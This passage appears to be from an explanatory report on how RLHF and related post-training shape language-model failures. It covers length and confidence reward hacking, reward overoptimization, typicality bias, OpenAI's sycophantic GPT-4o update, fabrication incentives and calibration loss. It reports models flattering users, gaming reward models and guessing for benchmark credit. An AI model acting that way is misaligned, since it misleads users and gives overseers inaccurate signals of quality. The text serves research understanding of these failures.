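One of Leng and colleagues' remedies changes the reward during PPO. The reward model first scores the answer without its confidence statement, which gives R. The final reward is

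R + 2(R − R̄)(s − 0.5)

where R̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose R̄ is 0.6. An answer that scores 1.0 earns 1.32 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.68 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.2 earns −0.12 with 90% confidence and 0.52 with 10%.

This remedy and another that retrained the reward model both improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Neither required new labels of which answers were correct. The first treats an answer as good if its reward is above average, so a persuasive wrong answer would still get a higher reward if it expressed high confidence.

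### Longer answers

Length is easier to measure than agreement or confidence, and it can account for a surprising share of the reward gained in training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. They grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group, so that any gain within a group could not come from writing longer answers.

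On WebGPT, a set of questions with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained after adjusting for length. For conversations with automatically generated preferences, 27% remained, and for technical questions ranked by upvotes, 53%. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that the preferred answer was as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original reward model had apparently learned little from the ratings apart from length.

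They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, an automated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the reward model. Any bias the judge has towards long answers can't fully explain these results, because the length-only model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Training for length had also changed the answers in some other way, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

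This is mainly a change of style, and the study doesn't measure whether the longer answers contained more errors. But extra length gives a model more chances to make an error if the added text makes new claims instead of rewording earlier ones.

### Familiar wording

Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar, which would help explain why trained models lose variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. (They are a different group from Zhang, Press and colleagues, who studied snowballing.) They model the learned reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being probable under the reference model:

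R(y) = quality(y) + α log π₀(y)

When this reward goes into the formula for the optimal policy, the bonus combines with the reference probability, and the optimum becomes proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( quality(y)/β )

When α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so a 3 to 1 ratio between two equally good answers becomes 9 to 1. Lowering β to 0.02 makes it 729 to 1. Even a slight preference for familiar wording among raters could therefore make a model tell the same joke almost every time, although the raters think other jokes are just as good.

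The narrowing affects how often each answer appears, not whether it is correct, so on creative tasks it is closer to a change of style than to an error. Zhang, Yu and colleagues counter it with a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, which suggests that much of the variety remains in the model's weights.

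Typicality bias can't be the only cause of lost diversity, since the Olmo 3 Think models lost most of their diversity before any preference training. Dierking and colleagues also found a loss of steerability, so a better prompt may not always recover the diversity that training has suppressed.

### When the score rises and quality falls

All these biases become more harmful as training optimizes more strongly for the reward model's scores. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that a reward model learns from limited feedback and can assign inaccurate values to answers unlike those in its data. At first, answers that score higher are usually better. With further optimization, the language model increasingly produces answers whose scores are too high, which researchers call overoptimization.

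Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score roughly followed

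gold score = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b log d).

In an invented example where a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, even though the smaller reward model gives the chosen answers higher scores than before. In the experiments, the gold score rose further with larger reward models and more comparison data.

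The gold model made true quality easy to measure, but it was still a reward model and could have made some of the same mistakes as the smaller ones. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the reward model's score, the judgment of a person with limited time, and whether the answer is correct. If only the reward model is mistaken, people will notice that the answers have got worse. If training also exploits the weaknesses of the people whose judgments the reward model learned from, both the score and human approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

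### Errors that raters catch

Raters do penalize many failures. Sharma and colleagues found in their regression that raters preferred truthful answers, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study readily spotted irrelevant evidence and arguments that changed sides. Training on such judgments can make visible errors rarer. The byte-by-byte model repeated itself less after DPO, which fits this pattern.

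Fixing obvious errors can make the remaining ones look more deceptive, even if no answer has become more persuasive. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 wrong answers are obviously wrong and 40 are subtly wrong. If raters approve 20% of the obvious errors and 70% of the subtle ones, they approve 40 wrong answers in total. If training then fixes 50 of the obvious errors, raters approve only 30 wrong answers, but the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 40% to 60%. Wen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

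Better information can change what training rewards. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, giving both models the full passage made accuracy a much easier way to earn reward. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which made them more accurate and made their remaining errors mislead people far less often. For tasks without an answer key, developers could give raters more time, critiques from another model, or a debate between two models. But Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tested such help on subtle errors that mislead people.

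Even a perfect judge can choose only among the answers a model writes. Sharma and colleagues told a Claude model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers to each, and compared two ways of picking the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% of the picks were sycophantic, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user.

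## GPT-3.5 and its successors in use

The name GPT-3.5 covers several models, only some of which OpenAI trained with RLHF. For most of 2022, OpenAI did not say which. Outside researchers therefore studied one of these models believing that it showed the effects of RLHF, when OpenAI had trained it with a form of supervised fine-tuning.

### How OpenAI trained each model

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default on its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, and named RLHF as the core technique. OpenAI added in a footnote that it had trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe later.

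OpenAI published the description late that year, in an index of models for researchers. It called the other method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". This method is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. People select the examples, but the model only learns to imitate them.

| Model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
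| code-davinci-002 | None; a base model for code and text |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME, starting from code-davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | An improved text-davinci-003, optimized for chat |

The index does not list a separate training method for gpt-3.5-turbo. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but collecting data slightly differently. The GPT-3.5 that snowballed false claims in the tests by Zhang, Press and colleagues was therefore an RLHF model, unlike text-davinci-002.

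Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because their training data may also differ. OpenAI warned in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so even two models trained with the same method may have learned from different data.

### A narrowing blamed on RLHF

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus, described how text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answer where GPT-3 gave many different ones. Some of the experiments used requests for random numbers. The original title ended with "due to RLHF".

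Within two weeks, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and corrected the post. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalled discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and said no one had objected. OpenAI's footnote had been public since January, but janus found it only while writing the correction.

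The observations were still valid, but they were now evidence that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs. Janus still thought RLHF could do the same. In one example from the original post, a model rewarded for positive sentiment kept producing stories that turned into wedding parties.

Even with the correction, RLHF may have indirectly narrowed text-davinci-002's outputs. A commenter asked Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, which models had written the highly rated samples used in FeedME. He answered that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those were RLHF models with narrow outputs, text-davinci-002 could have learned the narrowness by imitating them. The Olmo 3 Think models lost variety in a similar way, by imitating two closely related models. OpenAI did not say how it had trained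 the models that wrote the FeedME samples, so it is unknown whether this happened to text-davinci-002.

The post compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3, but OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a different model, code-davinci-002. Pretraining could therefore also account for part of the difference.

Later comparisons also disagreed. A LessWrong post titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where an RLHF model had higher entropy than a base model. A commenter who had read samples had the opposite impression, that text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002. The commenter hadn't worked with code-davinci-002, and conceded that comparing either model with davinci might be unfair.

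To attribute a failure to RLHF, a researcher needs to know the training method, the source of the training text and the starting checkpoint. Outsiders studying text-davinci-002 were wrong about the method and knew little about the source of the text.

### Did RLHF make InstructGPT fabricate more?

The research version of InstructGPT did go through RLHF, and OpenAI published results for GPT-3, an SFT model and the RLHF model side by side. On summarization and similar tasks, labelers found invented information in 41.4% of GPT-3's outputs, 7.8% of the SFT model's and 17.2% of InstructGPT's, according to the figures that OpenAI posted with its announcement. (The paper's figure for InstructGPT is 21%, in results that combine models of different sizes.)

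This comparison doesn't establish how much RLHF changed the fabrication rate, though some readers have concluded that RLHF more than doubled it. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the comparison for 16 passes through the contractors' answers and used the reward model to choose the final checkpoint. The RLHF models started from a different version of GPT-3, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The published rates don't include this starting model, so RLHF may have raised fabrication from a low level, or the starting model may already have fabricated more than the SFT model did.

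A model can also avoid inventing things by saying little. To separate greater truthfulness from saying less, OpenAI used trained classifiers to judge whether answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, were true and whether they were informative. The table covers the 175-billion-parameter models with two prompts. One shows examples of questions and answers, and the other, a cautious prompt, also tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

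| Model | Plain prompt: true | Plain prompt: true and informative | Cautious prompt: true | Cautious prompt: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO alone | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining updates) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the plain prompt, InstructGPT gave false answers 29% of the time and the SFT model 49%, and nearly half of the SFT model's true answers contained no useful information. With the cautious prompt, InstructGPT gave false answers 39% of the time and the SFT model 15%.

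Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain this reversal, since the model trained with PPO and no pretraining updates was more truthful than the SFT model with both prompts. InstructGPT differs from that PPO model only in the pretraining updates. In the smallest models (1.3 billion parameters), these updates lowered the share of truthful answers with the plain prompt from 54.6% to 29.7%, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2% at that size. Some of the fabrication attributed to RLHF could also come from the pretraining updates, but OpenAI's posted fabrication rates don't separate their effect from that of RLHF.

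John Schulman, who led the development of ChatGPT, has argued that fine-tuning on human answers itself causes fabrication. He gave a lecture on the subject at Berkeley in April 2023, which Berkeley News presents in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder recounts his example of a training question that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with *Solo* as the right answer. If the model hasn't already learned the title, training it to give this answer also teaches it to produce a title when it lacks the information. If it has learned the title but is trained to imitate "I don't know", it may start to withhold information it has. The person writing the example can't see what information the model has, so they can't prevent either problem.

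Reinforcement learning could help here because it trains the model on its own answers. If wrong answers lose reward and admissions of ignorance don't, the model can learn to answer only when it has grounds to. The reward must then be higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one, but Ouyang and colleagues had asked the labelers who supplied their training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness.

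The 7.8% and 17.2% fabrication rates don't test Schulman's explanation, which concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory. OpenAI measured fabrication on tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains the needed facts. His account would seem to predict a high fabrication rate after SFT, but the SFT model's having the lowest rate on these tasks doesn't contradict it.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied answers from memory and found that the standard combination of SFT and reinforcement learning often leads to more false facts. They found that SFT encouraged fabrication when it trained the model on unfamiliar knowledge or text, as Schulman had suggested. In reinforcement learning, the usual rewards favoured longer and more detailed answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong.

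### Lost skills and new kinds of wrong answer

InstructGPT also got worse at some tasks GPT-3 had done well, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, without worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the translation task is from French into English.

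| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

On DROP, the SFT model already showed most of the decline in performance. The PPO model did much worse than the SFT model on SQuAD and translation. Because the two models had different starting points, these gaps only roughly indicate how much reinforcement learning reduced performance.

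Pretraining updates recovered much of the performance lost on SQuAD and translation, and raised performance on HellaSwag above its level before the drop. But they also reduced truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and used the original GPT-3 as the reference model. The scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell substantially. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty did not preserve diversity, although in theory it should preserve both diversity and benchmark performance.

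InstructGPT also made different kinds of mistakes from GPT-3. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 wrote that pumpkins are strong magnets and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from the feedback. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model may have learned to give hedged answers higher scores even when the correct answer was clear.

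Ouyang and colleagues also asked both models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced a mock-spiritual dialogue about the flavour of feet. InstructGPT wrote a measured paragraph on what "some experts believe" about the benefits, then added that there was no hard evidence. A careless reader would more easily mistake InstructGPT's answer for information. Ouyang and colleagues think the training data contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to reject them. They picked these prompts to illustrate known weaknesses, so the examples don't show how common such answers were.

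### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a more direct comparison. It gives results for the base model and for the same model after RLHF, but doesn't describe the stages in between.

On the multiple-choice parts of a set of school and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's ability. It had earlier described RLHF as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do, with less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. However, a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so these exams leave almost no room for an early mistake to affect later text. OpenAI didn't compare the two models on written answers, because its way of sampling them would have favoured the model that could follow instructions.

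Truthfulness did improve on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the RLHF model was much better. The model evidently learned to resist misconceptions without doing better on exams. OpenAI didn't separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning here either.

Calibration got worse after post-training. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, OpenAI compared the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was right. The average gap was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

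The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. Suppose a model thinks A is right with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't see which is right, so its expected rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β at 0.2, the optimum gives A a probability of

0.7·exp(3.5) / ( 0.7·exp(3.5) + 0.3·exp(1.5) ) ≈ 95%

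although A is still right only 70% of the time. The probability now reflects how strongly the model should favour A to earn reward, and no longer how likely A is to be true.

A model's token probabilities can become less calibrated even if the model still has accurate information about how likely a claim is to be true. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model puts the chance at 80%, a good assistant should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four answers out of five and "no" in the fifth. Its token probabilities would then be close to 100% for a statement that correctly expresses 80% confidence. But the overconfident scores that Leng and colleagues found after PPO suggest that stated confidence often fails to make up for the calibration lost in the token probabilities.

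### Wrong turns in conversation

Exams and fact questions mostly measure first errors. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, came closer to measuring what happens after a first error in finished chat models. They took fully specified tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving mathematics problems, and split the instructions into pieces. A simulated user then revealed one piece per turn. For example, the user might ask for a function that sorts names, and later add that it should ignore capital letters.

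Average performance across 15 models and six kinds of task was 39% lower when the instruction was split into pieces and given over several turns than when the model received it all at once. The models did almost as well with all the pieces in a single message as with the original wording. This suggests that splitting the instruction lost little information and that the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces across turns.

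Laban and colleagues ran each conversation repeatedly to measure the models' best performance separately from their consistency. Scores in the best runs fell by only about 15%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went.

The transcripts suggested that this happened because models often attempted a full answer before they had all the information and filled the gaps with assumptions. When later turns contradicted these assumptions, the models tended to patch their earlier answer instead of starting again. Reasoning models had the same problem. Repeating all the user's requirements at the end helped, but not enough to restore performance. Serval's reminder, by contrast, had repaired the counter in every run. A reminder of the right count replaces only one number, while a wrong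 assumption can affect many parts of a program.

The experiment shows a low recovery rate r in models that had been through extensive post-training, but it included no base models, so it can't show what post-training contributed. InstructGPT's training procedure may be one cause. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a bandit problem, a reinforcement-learning task that ends after a single action, in this case one response to one prompt. The reward model therefore scores a clarifying question without counting the better answer it would have made possible later, and may give a higher score to a guess that reads well.

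The training run was also short. It used 256,000 sampled answers, about eight per prompt, so the model got little training in correcting rare mistakes.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

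In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

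This is unusually direct evidence that rewards can add a failure, because it compares two versions of one product a few days apart and the developer knew what it had changed. The existing reward had apparently been suppressing sycophancy, so human feedback could reduce or increase it, depending on who gave the feedback and how much weight it had. Shapira and colleagues also expected the bias towards agreement to be strongest among users who rate answers to their own prompts. But OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the new signal, and it said the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy in some cases.

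The usual checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like the answers will tend to miss sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tell users what they like to hear.

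### Why models keep guessing

Language models also still fabricate information after several generations of post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fabrication begins as an ordinary statistical error in pretraining and persists because developers reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues start from the task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. A language model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. If facts follow no pattern that allows reliable classification, a model can't generate them reliably either. A base model's rate of false statements is, roughly, at least twice the error rate of the classifier derived from it. For birthdays, which can't be worked out from other facts, they link the rate to how often each birthday appears in the training text.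 If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound applies to well-calibrated base models that answer even when unsure. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it's unsure can escape it, so post-training could in principle remove most fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't because of how benchmarks are scored. Most leading benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

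They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would score −0.6 on average by answering, and does better to abstain.

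Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%.

The theory explains why guessing raises a model's expected score under such scoring. It doesn't show how much of any given model's fabrication comes from this incentive, since developers rarely disclose how far benchmark scores guide their training. The incentive isn't specific to human feedback. RLVR uses the same rule when it gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, while RLHF does so only if raters prefer a confident guess to an honest "I don't know".

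### Comparing one release with the next

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini includes a test with questions about public figures. The earlier reasoning model o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and fabricated information on 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly and fabricated information on 33%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

This difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI had used more of it for o3, but data, size and preference training can change between releases too. Improvements are also hard to attribute to a single cause. When a new model fabricates less than the last, better pretraining may have given it more knowledge, or post-training may have taught it to abstain.

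Comparing each model with its base version would at least separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, as in the GPT-4 comparison, but developers of the leading commercial models seldom offer a base version. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes an exception, a base model without instruction training that replaces the original GPT-3 base models. OpenAI doesn't present it as the starting point of text-davinci-002, despite the similar names, so comparing the two would repeat the mistake of using the wrong baseline.
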